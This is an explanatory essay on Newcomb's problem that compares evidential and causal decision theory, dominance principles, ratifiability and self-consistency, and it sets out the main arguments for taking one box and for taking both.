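# Choosing Against a Perfect Predictor: Dominance, One-Boxing and Self-Consistent Decision Theories

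## Newcomb's problem and the two demands on a theory of choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what she wants and believes. The agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Yesterday, a predictor forecast her choice, then put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. The agent knows these rules, knows that the predictor has an excellent record, and cares only about money.

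Her act and the forecast can combine in four ways:

| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes only the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. Yet the opaque box has nearly always been full for people who took it alone and empty for people who took both.

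A predictor is perfect if the agent is certain that its prediction matches her act. Two of the four outcomes require a mistaken prediction: she gets $1,001,000 only if she takes both boxes after a prediction of one, and nothing only if she takes one box after a prediction of both. She must therefore assign both outcomes probability zero. The remaining outcomes are $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. A two-boxer can still compare the entries in each column of the payoff table, but every column now contains an outcome that the agent is certain will not happen. Robert Nozick, who first published the problem, judged the case of an infallible predictor separately from that of a merely excellent one.

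The agent cannot escape the problem by choosing at random, because the opaque box stays empty if the predictor expects the agent to decide by some random event, such as a coin toss. It also matters little that the forecast was made yesterday. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, pointed out that the prediction could come at the same time as the choice or even after it, provided that the agent cannot affect it. An early forecast is just a convenient way to guarantee that.

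### Origins and the division of opinion

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle in 1960, according to the course chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Nozick heard it in 1963 from a friend of Newcomb's, the Princeton professor Martin David Kruskal. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) places their conversation at a cocktail party, which Nozick called "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick wrote about the puzzle in his dissertation, and in 1969 he published the essay that made it famous, *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*.

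One of the two principles in that title is expected utility, under which an agent weighs the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the act with the highest total. The other is dominance, under which an agent chooses one act over another if it turns out better whatever the state of the world. In most decisions the two agree, or dominance doesn't apply because no act is better in every state. Nozick argued that they seem to conflict in Newcomb's problem. Expected utility favors one-boxing, because one-boxing almost certainly yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing almost certainly yields $1,000. Dominance favors two-boxing, because the million is already in the opaque box or already absent, and in both cases the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

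Nozick reported in 1969 that nearly everyone found the answer obvious but that people split almost evenly over what it was. Readers who wrote to *Scientific American* leaned towards one box. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner gave a 1974 instalment of the magazine's mathematics column to Nozick, who had gone through the letters about an earlier column. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Another 13 called the problem's conditions impossible or inconsistent, four held that such a predictor would involve a logical contradiction, and five proposed some way of cheating.

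Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. The philosophy database PhilPapers surveyed them in 2020, and its *Survey Results* show that 39.0% of the 1,071 respondents who gave an answer accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2% towards one, and about 31% gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. The letters and the survey don't establish who is right, but they make it hard to believe that one side is simply missing something easy.

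### Two ways to compute expected value

Part of the collision disappears once "expected utility" gets a precise definition, because there are two candidates. Both begin with the agent's credences, meaning her degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Write C for her credence and V(O) for the value she places on an outcome O. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, set the two definitions side by side. The evidential expected value of an act A is

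EEV(A) = Σ C(O | A) × V(O),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes and C(O | A) is her credence in O on the supposition that she in fact does A. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act for which this sum is greatest. The causal expected value is

CEV(A) = Σ C(A □→ O) × V(O),

where A □→ O abbreviates "if she were to do A, O would result". Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of maximising this second sum.

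The arrow has a restricted meaning. To judge what would happen if she took both boxes, the agent holds the past fixed and asks what her act would cause. She may not reason backwards that, had she taken both, the predictor would have foreseen it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed using such conditionals in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked out the proposal in 1978. Lewis and others later built versions of CDT without such conditionals. All of these versions give the same answer in Newcomb's problem.

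Take EDT first, and let one dollar count as one unit of value. Suppose the agent thinks that the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever act she performs. If she takes one box, the million is there with probability *p*. If she takes both, it is there only when the predictor has erred, with probability 1 − *p*. So

EEV(one box) = *p* × 1,000,000

EEV(both boxes) = (1 − *p*) × 1,001,000 + *p* × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*.

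One-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000*p* is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when *p* is greater than 0.5005. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. At exactly 50.05%, the two acts have equal value.

| Accuracy of the predictor | EDT's value for one box | EDT's value for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 50.05% | 500,500 | 500,500 |
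| 90% | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| 95% | 950,000 | 51,000 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The threshold is so low because the visible prize is much smaller than the hidden one. Lewis gave a general formula for the threshold. Let *r* be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, and average the predictor's estimated accuracies for the two acts, which may differ. EDT favours one box exactly when that average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. If value is proportional to money, *r* is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005. An agent who values the second half-million much less than the first would have a somewhat larger *r* and so a slightly higher threshold. A perfect predictor exceeds the threshold for any agent who values the million more than the thousand.

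EDT uses the probability of a forecast given an act, but a statement such as "the predictor is right 90% of the time" may instead give the probability of an act given a forecast. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) credits this distinction to the philosopher Isaac Levi. If there are a thousand players, the predictor might expect 100 to take one box, of whom 90 do, and 900 to take both, of whom 810 do. Forecasts of each kind are then right 90% of the time. But 180 people took one box, including 90 who were expected to take both, so a one-boxer's chance of finding the million is only 50%. With a perfect predictor the two probabilities agree, because every one-boxer finds a full box and every two-boxer an empty one.

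Now CDT. The agent has some credence *q* that the million is in the opaque box. Since she knows that her act has no effect on what is in there, *q* is also her credence that she would find the million if she took one box, and her credence that she would find it if she took both. Therefore

CEV(one box) = *q* × 1,000,000

CEV(both boxes) = *q* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × 1,000 = *q* × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

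The difference is exactly $1,000 whatever the value of *q*. An agent who is sure that the box is full expects $1,001,000 from taking both boxes and $1,000,000 from taking one, while an agent who is sure that it is empty expects $1,000 and $0. The predictor's accuracy does not enter the calculation, so the result is the same even if the predictor is perfect.

The disagreement is entirely about the probability of the million. EDT uses a different probability for each act, because each act is evidence about the forecast, while CDT uses the same probability for both, because neither act can alter the forecast. (A few philosophers have disputed that EDT recommends one-boxing and CDT two-boxing. Spencer and Wells cite Ellery Eells, who argued that EDT leads to two boxes, and Wolfgang Spohn, who argued that CDT leads to one.) Calculating expected utility persuades neither side, because one-boxers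 reject the causal formula and two-boxers reject the evidential one. A two-boxer who wants to convince the other side needs an argument that relies on neither formula, and dominance looks like such an argument.

### Dominance and the proviso it needs

Decision theorists compare acts across a set of states, which are mutually exclusive ways the world might be that together cover every possibility. Each state must also be compatible with each act. One act dominates another if, for some such set, it has a better outcome in every state. With the states "the million is in the box" and "the million is not in the box", two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 in the first state and $1,000 instead of nothing in the second.

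Nobody can accept, however, that a dominant act is always the one to choose. Spencer and Wells show why with a case adapted from the philosopher James Joyce. A moviegoer parks her car, and an extortionist tells her to pay $10 or come back to a smashed windshield. She has excellent reason to believe the threat, and a new windshield costs $1,000. Her costs are as follows:

| | Windshield unbroken | Windshield broken |
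|---|---|---|
| **Pay the extortionist** | $10 | $1,010 |
| **Refuse** | $0 | $1,000 |

Refusing saves her $10 if the windshield survives and $10 if it does not. Refusing dominates paying, and she should obviously pay.

The mistake is comparing outcomes within a column. Suppose she refuses and returns to broken glass. The cell directly above hers shows a loss of $1,010, but she would have lost only $10 by paying, because paying would have moved her into the other column. A comparison within a column shows what an agent would gain by acting otherwise only if acting otherwise would leave her in the same column. A student makes the same mistake if she reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, because studying affects whether she passes.

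So dominance reasoning applies only when the states are independent of the act. One-boxers and two-boxers agree on this but disagree about what independence means. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes three senses. An act and a state are logically independent if each can occur with or without the other. They are probabilistically independent if learning of the act would not change the agent's credence in the state. They are causally independent if neither influences the other. Logical independence is clearly too weak, since it holds even in a case of extortion, where a person can pay and still find her windshield broken. EDT instead requires probabilistic independence, and CDT requires causal independence.

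The windshield case cannot settle which kind of independence the proviso requires, because its states are neither causally nor probabilistically independent of the act. Paying affects whether the windshield breaks, and so is also evidence about whether it will. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act has no influence on whether the million is in the box but is strong evidence about it, so the states are causally but not probabilistically independent of the act. The dominance argument for taking both boxes therefore succeeds if the proviso requires only causal independence, but if it requires probabilistic independence, the argument fails for the same reason as the moviegoer's argument for refusing to pay.

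A one-boxer may add that the states can be defined differently. Schmidtz and Wright set the usual table beside one whose columns are "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. Unlike the usual states, these pass the probabilistic test of independence, since the chance that the predictor is correct may well be the same for both acts. But they fail the causal test, which the usual states pass, because the forecast has already been made and the agent's act makes it correct or mistaken.

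| States | Is the act evidence about the state? | Does the act influence the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Windshield broken or unbroken | Yes | Yes |
| Million in the box or not | Yes | No |
| Predictor correct or mistaken | No | Yes |

Redrawing the table therefore gives a one-boxer no argument against someone who already cares about causal independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for a causal decision theorist, it is enough for dominance to apply under one accurate description of the problem, even if it does not apply under another.

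Nozick at first proposed the probabilistic proviso but abandoned it because of a case about inheritance, which Gardner's column also describes. A man knows that his father is either S, who carried a gene for a fatal disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, or T, who did not. The gene also inclines people towards scholarly life. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that an academic career would be a sign that S is his father, so he takes up baseball to avoid the disease. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The career is evidence about the gene but does not affect it. If the probabilistic proviso were right, the man could not appeal to the fact that he would be happier as an academic whether or not he has the gene. Nozick concluded that dominance fails only where the act influences the state.

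The inheritance case counts against the probabilistic proviso, but less than it may seem to. Nozick warned that nobody can settle a hard case just by pointing to an easy one with the same structure, since whatever makes the easy one easy might also be a reason to treat it differently. Anyone who relies on the parallel needs to explain why Newcomb's problem feels less clear. The link between act and state is also looser in the inheritance case than with a perfect predictor, where it is as tight as possible.

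### Three kinds of self-consistency

Dominance constrains a single choice at a single moment. Decision theorists also ask that a theory be self-consistent, meaning that its recommendations agree with what the agent knows she is about to do, with her earlier plans, and with her choice of which theory to follow. An act or theory can meet one of these demands and fail another.

An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks best once the agent is certain that she will choose it. Suppose a commuter can drive home by the highway or a back road, and believes that the other drivers think much as she does. If she settles on the back road, she should expect the others to have settled on it too, so the highway looks better. If she settles on the highway, the back road looks better for the same reason. Neither route is ratifiable for her, even though her own car makes no difference to the traffic.

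By the causal calculation, only two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem. An agent who is certain that she will take one box, and who trusts the predictor, must believe that the million is there and that taking both would bring her $1,001,000. An agent who is certain that she will take both must believe that the opaque box is empty, and she still prefers $1,000 to nothing. The evidential calculation is harder at full certainty, because the conditional probability of a state given an act is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the act, and this ratio is undefined when the act has probability zero. If the agent has even slight doubt about what she will do, the ratio is defined and EDT still favours one box, since its conditional probabilities do not depend on how likely she is to choose either act. Each theory's recommended act therefore passes that theory's own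 test, and ratifiability counts against one-boxing only if the causal calculation is the right one.

A theory of choice is *dynamically consistent* if an agent who follows it carries out the plans that the theory earlier ranked best. Suppose two neighbours agree to help paint each other's fences, one on Saturday and the other on Sunday. On Saturday morning, the best plan for the neighbour whose fence is first is to accept the help and return it, since the other would not come without expecting help in return. By Sunday the first fence is dry, and staying at home looks better. If the neighbour's theory approves the plan on Saturday and staying at home on Sunday, though nothing unexpected has happened in between, it is dynamically inconsistent.

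In Newcomb's problem, CDT favours a plan to take one box but later recommends taking both. If the agent makes her plan before the predictor studies her, the plan can still influence the forecast. CDT therefore ranks a firm plan to take one box far above a firm plan to take both, at $1,000,000 against $1,000 if the predictor is perfect. When she later stands before the boxes, CDT ranks taking both $1,000 higher. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes CDT's advice as suboptimal *ex ante*, judged by what the agent would earlier have wanted to commit herself to. Some of the letter-writers in Gardner's column said that if the predictor had not yet made the forecast when they began to think about the problem, they would do their best to settle on one box. Some hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick replied that they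 "gave the predictor too little credit".

Two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable act under the causal calculation, but the same calculation ruled it out at the planning stage. Calling a theory "self-consistent" without saying in which sense could count in favour of either one-boxing or two-boxing.

*Self-endorsement* concerns the choice of a theory rather than an act. A theory endorses itself if an agent who uses it to decide which theory to follow from now on chooses that same theory. By analogy, a committee's simple-majority rule fails to endorse itself if the members use it to adopt a two-thirds rule for all future decisions.

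*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) argues that a correct theory of choice should endorse its own use, and that CDT does not. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) reaches the same verdict by imagining an agent who can rewrite its own decision procedure, and borrows an older term to call CDT "not self-recommending". At any given moment, CDT ranks highest a procedure that keeps choosing by the causal relations as they stood at that moment, rather than EDT or any other theory that always takes one box. Suppose the agent switches to this procedure at noon. If a predictor examines the agent at one o'clock, it will be examining the new procedure, so the switch can cause the million to be in the box, and the agent will take one box. If the predictor finished its examination at eleven, nothing done at noon can affect the prediction, and the agent will still take both boxes.

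## The case for two boxes from causal dominance

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, the causal decision theorists Gibbard and Harper (1978) proposed that someone weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act she is considering. In Newcomb's problem, she would get whatever is already in the opaque box whichever choice she makes, so leaving the visible $1,000 behind would make her that much poorer.

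In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis traced the disagreement to two kinds of conditional. One-boxers rely on the indicative conditional that if the chooser takes one box, she will be a millionaire. Two-boxers can agree that this is almost certainly true, but they rely on the counterfactual that if she took only one box, she would be $1,000 poorer than she will be after taking both. In Lewis's view, she never has a choice between a million and a thousand dollars, because nothing she does now can change whether the million is in the box.

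One-boxing would still give her good evidence that she is rich. In his *Letter to David Lewis* (written in 1972, printed in 1980), Stalnaker replied that "only an ostrich" would treat such evidence as a reason to act. Someone who has just chosen should bet on getting the million if she took one box and against it if she took both. Stalnaker argued that the two-boxer has no cause for regret, since acting differently could have changed only the fair odds on that bet, not the facts.

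A formula due to the philosopher Brian Skyrms shows exactly which evidence CDT ignores. Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, uses it to compare the two theories. Let each K be a full hypothesis about the matters that the agent's act does not influence, and let V(AK) be the value she expects from act A if K is true. Then

EEV(A) = Σ C(K | A) × V(AK)

CEV(A) = Σ C(K) × V(AK).

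EDT differs from CDT only in using the probability of K given the act. Both theories count the act's likely effects, because these are already part of V(AK).

The values CDT assigns to the options can still depend on what the agent expects herself to do. With a perfect predictor, if she has credence *b* that she will take both boxes, her credence that the million is there is 1 − *b*.

| Her credence that she will take both | CDT's value for one box | CDT's value for both boxes |
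|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 |

CDT compares the two entries within a row. Gallow points out that EDT instead compares how one-boxing looks to someone sure they will one-box with how two-boxing looks to someone sure they will two-box. In this case, it compares the $1,000,000 in the top row with the $1,000 in the bottom row.

### The argument and what CDT guarantees

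One act causally dominates another if it has a better outcome in every one of a set of states that the agent knows she cannot causally influence. Spencer and Wells state the standard argument for two boxes as follows:

1. If one available act causally dominates another, it is irrational to choose the second.
2. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes causally dominates taking only the opaque box.
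3. Therefore, rationality requires the agent to take both boxes.

Neither premise mentions expected value, so someone who has no view about CDT's formula could accept both. Anyone who does accept the formula is committed to the first premise, because CDT never selects a causally dominated act. To prove this, take the states across which A dominates B, and divide them finely enough that an act and a state together settle the outcome. Write V(AS) for the value of that outcome. Since the agent knows that her act has no influence on S, her credence that A would produce this outcome by way of S is simply her credence in S. So CEV(A) = Σ C(S) × V(AS), and

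CEV(A) − CEV(B) = Σ C(S) × [V(AS) − V(BS)].

Every difference in square brackets is positive, because A has the better outcome in every state. The credences are never negative and add up to 1, so at least one is positive. The sum is therefore positive, and B cannot have the highest causal expected value.

The argument also applies to problems without boxes or predictors, such as a prisoner's dilemma played against a twin, which Joyce (2016) describes in *Causal Decision Theory*. The prisoner's choice won't affect the twin's, and the prisoner will spend less time in jail by confessing, whether the twin confesses or keeps quiet.

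### A friend who can see into the box

Two-boxers sometimes illustrate the argument with a spectator. Suppose the opaque box has a glass back, and a friend who wants the agent to be as rich as possible sits behind it. If the friend sees a million dollars, she will hope that the agent takes both boxes. If she sees nothing, she will hope for the same, since the agent will otherwise go home with nothing. She cannot speak, but the agent can work out what she would advise. It seems perverse for the agent to ignore that advice, knowing it would come from a well-wisher with more information.

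An evidential decision theorist can agree with the advice the friend would give. Once a trustworthy friend has told the agent what is in the box, the agent's act is no longer evidence about its contents, and EDT also recommends taking both boxes. (With a perfect predictor, however, an agent who hears that the box is full must be certain that she will not take both.) But the friend has not spoken, so the agent's act is still evidence about what the friend can see. According to the evidentialist, an agent can adopt the advice she would receive in either case only if her own act is not evidence about which case she is in.

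Some restriction of this kind is necessary, since a friend who could foresee the state of the moviegoer's windshield would always advise against paying the extortionist. But either a causal or an evidential restriction would handle that case, so appealing to the friend behind the box only reopens the earlier dispute over independence. Evidentialists have their own version of the proof above. If no act is evidence about which state obtains, then C(S | A) equals C(S), and the same subtraction shows that EDT never selects an act that another dominates across those states. Each theory respects dominance by its own standard of independence. A two-boxer who appeals to causal dominance and a one-boxer who denies that dominance applies both presuppose their own theory's standard. Lewis reached a similar impasse over the wealth of one-boxers. He thought the predictor was merely rewarding irrationality,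 but he conceded that one-boxers could consistently deny this.

### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells favour two boxes, yet they reject the first premise of the standard argument. Their case against it starts with a predictor called the Frustrater. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope that holds $40. The two boxes together hold $100, and yesterday the Frustrater divided the money according to its prediction:

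| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take A** | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| **Take B** | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| **Take the envelope** | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The Frustrater is reliable, and the agent knows all of this. Spencer and Wells judge that she ought to take the envelope. CDT never agrees. Let *a*, *b* and *e* be her credences in the three predictions, in the order of the columns. Then

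CEV(A) = 100*b* + 50*e*

CEV(B) = 100*a* + 50*e*

CEV(envelope) = 40.

The first two values add up to 100(*a* + *b* + *e*), which is 100. At least one of the boxes must therefore be worth $50 or more under CDT, so the envelope can never rank first. If the Frustrater is perfect, the agent is certain that whichever box she takes will be empty, yet CDT still recommends taking one. Other critics describe related problems for CDT. *Frustration and Delay* presents a case in which CDT recommends turning down a free $1,000, and *Causal Decision Theory is false* presents one in which it recommends a bet that the agent is certain to lose.

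Choosing a box by coin toss would be worth $50 on average, so Spencer and Wells suppose either that the agent cannot randomise or that the Frustrater detects and severely punishes randomising. They also describe an everyday counterpart, in which a commuter among like-minded drivers can avoid two unpredictable highways by taking a ferry that is only slightly slower than the faster highway.

Some causal theorists stand by CDT's advice. Gallow's review, *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, examines Joyce's defence of it in a closely related case. Applied to the Frustrater, Joyce's view is that the agent should deliberate until A and B look equally good, at $50 each, and then pick one by a process that no longer responds to reasons. Joyce suggests that the envelope attracts us because we confuse this choice with a two-stage one, in which the agent first decides whether to give up the envelope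 and only later chooses a box. CDT recommends the envelope in the two-stage version, because giving it up would cause her to make a later pick that the Frustrater has probably foreseen.

Gallow finds the defence hard to accept. In both versions, picking happens after rational deliberation has finished and probably leads to the bad box. If that counts against picking in one version, it is unclear why it should not in the other. The objection seems right. It shows that Joyce's account does not fully explain away the envelope's appeal, though it does not show that the envelope is the rational choice.

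### A counterexample to causal dominance itself

The Frustrater is a problem for CDT but not for the dominance principle, because neither box causally dominates the envelope. Each box is empty in one of the three states. Spencer and Wells therefore build a second case, the Semi-Frustrater, in which the sensible act is causally dominated.

The agent must press a white or a black button, with either hand. She receives the contents of the box of the same colour, plus $5 if she uses her right hand. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. The Semi-Frustrater has tried to put the $100 in the box she will not choose, but it scanned only half of her brain. It predicts the colour correctly 90% of the time if she uses her right hand and only 50% of the time if she uses her left.

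| | $100 in the white box | $100 in the black box |
|---|---|---|
| **White, right hand** | $105 | $5 |
| **White, left hand** | $100 | $0 |
| **Black, right hand** | $5 | $105 |
| **Black, left hand** | $0 | $100 |

Pressing either button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left in both states, and the agent has no influence over where the money is. Pressing a button with the right hand therefore causally dominates pressing it with the left. But an agent who uses her right hand has only a 10% chance of getting the $100, so she can expect 0.1 × $105 + 0.9 × $5 = $15. If she uses her left hand, she has a 50% chance and can expect $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that she should use her left hand, so rational agents sometimes choose causally dominated acts.

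One-boxers can argue in the same way, since people who habitually take one box end up richer than people who choose the dominating act of taking both. A two-boxer who accepts the left-handed answer therefore seems to have no way left to resist one-boxing. Spencer and Wells reply that one-boxers and two-boxers choose in different circumstances. One-boxers usually choose in a room with more than a million dollars in it and two-boxers in a room with $1,000, whereas everyone who faces the Semi-Frustrater chooses in a room with exactly $105. They put more weight on whether the agent can knowingly follow CDT's advice. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who resolves to maximise causal expected value can know both that she will take two boxes and that this maximises it. But when she faces the Semi-Frustrater, as soon as she is confident that she will press white with her right hand, she is also confident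 that the money is in the black box.

Ignorance can produce counterexamples too. Spencer and Wells imagine a firefighter who worked out the value of entering a burning building by each of three doors, but has lost the card with her results. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the other two scored 0 and 10, but not which was which, and everyone inside will die if she stops to recalculate. She should take the middle door, even if the right-hand door causally dominates both of the others without her knowing it. Her choice, as with the Semi-Frustrater, should depend on what she is able to know about her options.

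Like Spencer and Wells, Gallow has causalist sympathies but gives up the principle. Gallow's revised causal theory recommends taking both boxes, but in some unusual cases it recommends a causally dominated act, and Gallow counts this in the theory's favour.

### Guidance and actual value

If causal dominance fails, two-boxers need another argument. Spencer and Wells start from the *actual value* of an act, the value of the outcome that would in fact result from it. An agent ought objectively to choose the act with the highest actual value, but often she can't tell which act that is. Suppose she must choose one of three boxes. The middle box holds $9, one of the outer boxes holds $10, and the other is empty. The objectively best choice is the box with $10, but rationality requires her to take the $9 because she doesn't know which outer box holds the $10.

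On this view, rational requirements must be able to guide the agent. Actual value can guide her if she is in a position to know that a particular act has the highest actual value, and would still be in a position to know this on the supposition that she chooses that act. Spencer and Wells call this *stable access*. They need the second condition because an agent can lose this knowledge as soon as she acts on it. In a version of the case with a second $9 box in the middle, a reliable predictor puts the $10 in the outer box on the side the agent will not choose from. If she rightly expects to take the middle-left box, she may know that the outer-right box holds the $10. But on the supposition that she reaches for it, she should think the predictor foresaw this and put the money on the left. She should take one of the $9 boxes instead.

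Their replacement, which they call the Objective Argument, runs as follows:

1. If an agent has stable access to the fact that one act has the highest actual value, rationality requires that act.
2. In Newcomb's problem, she has stable access to the fact that taking both boxes has the highest actual value.
3. Therefore, rationality requires her to take both boxes.

The agent need not know whether taking both boxes will get her $1,000 or $1,001,000. It is enough for her to know that taking both will get her $1,000 more than taking one would, and she still knows this supposing that she takes both. The silent friend helps show how the principle differs from causal dominance. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows which act the friend would recommend. With the Semi-Frustrater, she knows that the friend would recommend pressing a button with her right hand, but not which button, so actual value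 cannot guide her and the first premise does not apply.

Stable access also differs from ratifiability. In an example from Skyrms, a reliable predictor has placed money under three shells. If it predicted that the agent would choose the first shell, it put $1 there and nothing under the others. If it predicted the second or third, it put $9 under the predicted shell, $10 under the other of those two, and nothing under the first. Only the first shell is ratifiable. A rule that always ranks ratifiable acts above the rest would have the agent choose it for $1, even if she were highly confident that she would choose another shell. Such a rule recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Spencer and Wells reject it and do not use it in their argument for two-boxing.

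The new principle is safer than causal dominance because it applies to fewer cases, which is also a drawback. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer combine Newcomb's problem with the Frustrater. The agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing at least $40, or she can pay $20 for the same envelope. One predictor distributes $200 between the boxes as the Frustrater does. Another adds $40 to the envelope and to each box if it predicts that she will pay. Borchert and Spencer argue that anyone who favours two boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater should take the envelope here without paying. With perfect predictors, EDT values paying at $60, the free envelope at $40 and each box at nothing, so it recommends paying. CDT recommends a box, because the average of the two boxes is always $60 more than the envelope. No weighted average of the two theories'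 values selects the free envelope either. Gallow's theory selects the boxes, and a later theory of Spencer's selects paying.

Taking the envelope without paying causally dominates paying for it, because it leaves the agent $20 better off in every state. Causal dominance would once have settled the choice between them, but Spencer and Wells can no longer appeal to it. The Objective Argument doesn't apply either, because no act in this case stably has the highest actual value. Spencer and Wells therefore have an argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but no general account of when a two-boxer's reasoning should prevail.

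A one-boxer can resist the Objective Argument by denying that agents ought objectively to maximise actual value. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who favours one box, suggested to Spencer and Wells that actual value be replaced with the value an agent would expect from an act if she knew every fact about which her acts give no evidence. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing scores $1,000,000 by this measure and two-boxing $1,000. Spencer and Wells reply with the Frustrater case. If box A holds $100, then A is surely the objectively best choice, yet the $40 envelope still scores higher on Ahmed's measure. This is a serious objection to the measure. It also shows that the Objective Argument depends on a large concession from one-boxers, because anyone who accepts actual value as the objective standard agrees to hold fixed what is already in the box when comparing the acts.

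### The replacement argument with a perfect predictor

Spencer and Wells describe their predictor as uncannily good, not perfect, but the Objective Argument also works if the predictor cannot err. Suppose the agent is certain that the prediction matches her act. On the supposition that she takes both boxes, she is still $1,000 better off than if she had taken one, as in the causal test of ratifiability, so her access to the fact is stable.

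A perfect predictor changes the two-boxer's position in one respect. She can hope for $1,001,000 if the predictor is fallible, but if it is perfect and she knows that she will follow the Objective Argument, she also knows that she will leave with exactly $1,000.

The second premise also comes to depend on a counterfactual that is harder to assess. A two-boxer must hold that if she had taken only the opaque box, she would have found it empty, although she is certain that no one who takes only that box ever finds it empty. *Two-boxing is irrational* reports that Gibbard and Harper accept this consequence even for an "infallible" predictor, meaning one who in fact always predicts correctly. It questions whether English conditionals work that way but lets them stipulate that theirs do.

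The stipulation causes no difficulty if the predictor is always right but could have been wrong, since the agent can then coherently suppose that she takes one box and finds nothing. But if she is certain of the match because something makes a mismatch impossible, she has to imagine an impossible outcome to evaluate one-boxing. In that case the second premise, which Spencer and Wells call uncontroversial, needs its own defence.

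## The case for one box from evidence and from results

A two-boxer who faces a perfect predictor must judge one-boxing by an outcome she is certain will not happen. An evidential decision theorist avoids this difficulty because she gives no weight to outcomes that require a mistaken prediction.

The standard form of EDT comes from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) explains that Jeffrey treated acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, so an agent can have a degree of belief in any of them, including her own future acts. An act's value is its "news value", meaning that one act is better than another if she would be more pleased to learn that she was going to perform it. Causes still matter, but only as a source of evidence. If a student knows that studying helps people pass, learning that she will study is good news about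 her result.

EDT also gives each act the same value however the agent draws the decision table, whether the columns describe the contents of the box or the predictor's success. Khan counts this as a merit, since many versions of CDT require the agent to start from states that her acts do not influence.

Some defenders of one-boxing question the counterfactuals that two-boxers rely on. The philosopher Terence Horgan argued in 1981 that an agent may use counterfactuals that run from her choice back to the earlier prediction, so that if she took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would be a millionaire. *Two-boxing is irrational* grants two-boxers their counterfactuals and criticizes their aim instead. Someone who has decided to take both boxes expects $1,000 and believes that one-boxers get a million, so she can't be aiming simply to get the most money. Her aim must be to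 get more than she would have got by taking one box.

According to the paper, a counterfactual aim justifies an act only if, combined with the agent's beliefs, it gives her another aim that she can state without a counterfactual. For example, a businesswoman may want to earn more than her rival would have earned in her place. If she believes the rival would have earned a million, she can aim to earn more than a million. The corresponding aim for a two-boxer is to get more than nothing, and by her own evidence one-boxing would achieve that too. But a causal decision theorist has little reason to accept this requirement, because comparing what each act would bring about is the basis of CDT.

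### Dominance for an evidentialist

EDT's own dominance principle applies only when the states are probabilistically independent of the act. In Newcomb's problem, the strength of the dependence is the amount by which taking one box, rather than both, raises her credence in the million:

*g* = C(million | one box) − C(million | both boxes).

The evidential value of each act is 1,000,000 times her credence in the million given that act, with an extra 1,000 for two-boxing. So

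EEV(one box) − EEV(both boxes) = 1,000,000*g* − 1,000.

If *g* is zero, her act is no evidence about the contents of the box, and EDT favours two boxes by $1,000, the same margin as CDT. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates this by leaving out the predictor, so both theories recommend taking both boxes. With a perfect predictor, *g* is 1, so the contents fail the independence test by the largest possible margin.

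### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The most popular argument for one-boxing appeals to results. Lewis recalled one-boxers putting it as a taunt: "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a version that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price published in 2012:

1. On average, people who take one box in Newcomb's problem get more than people who take both.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
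3. Therefore, taking one box foreseeably does better.
4. Therefore, CDT recommends the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that taking one box is rational. If the predictor is perfect, the first premise holds for every individual, not just on average.

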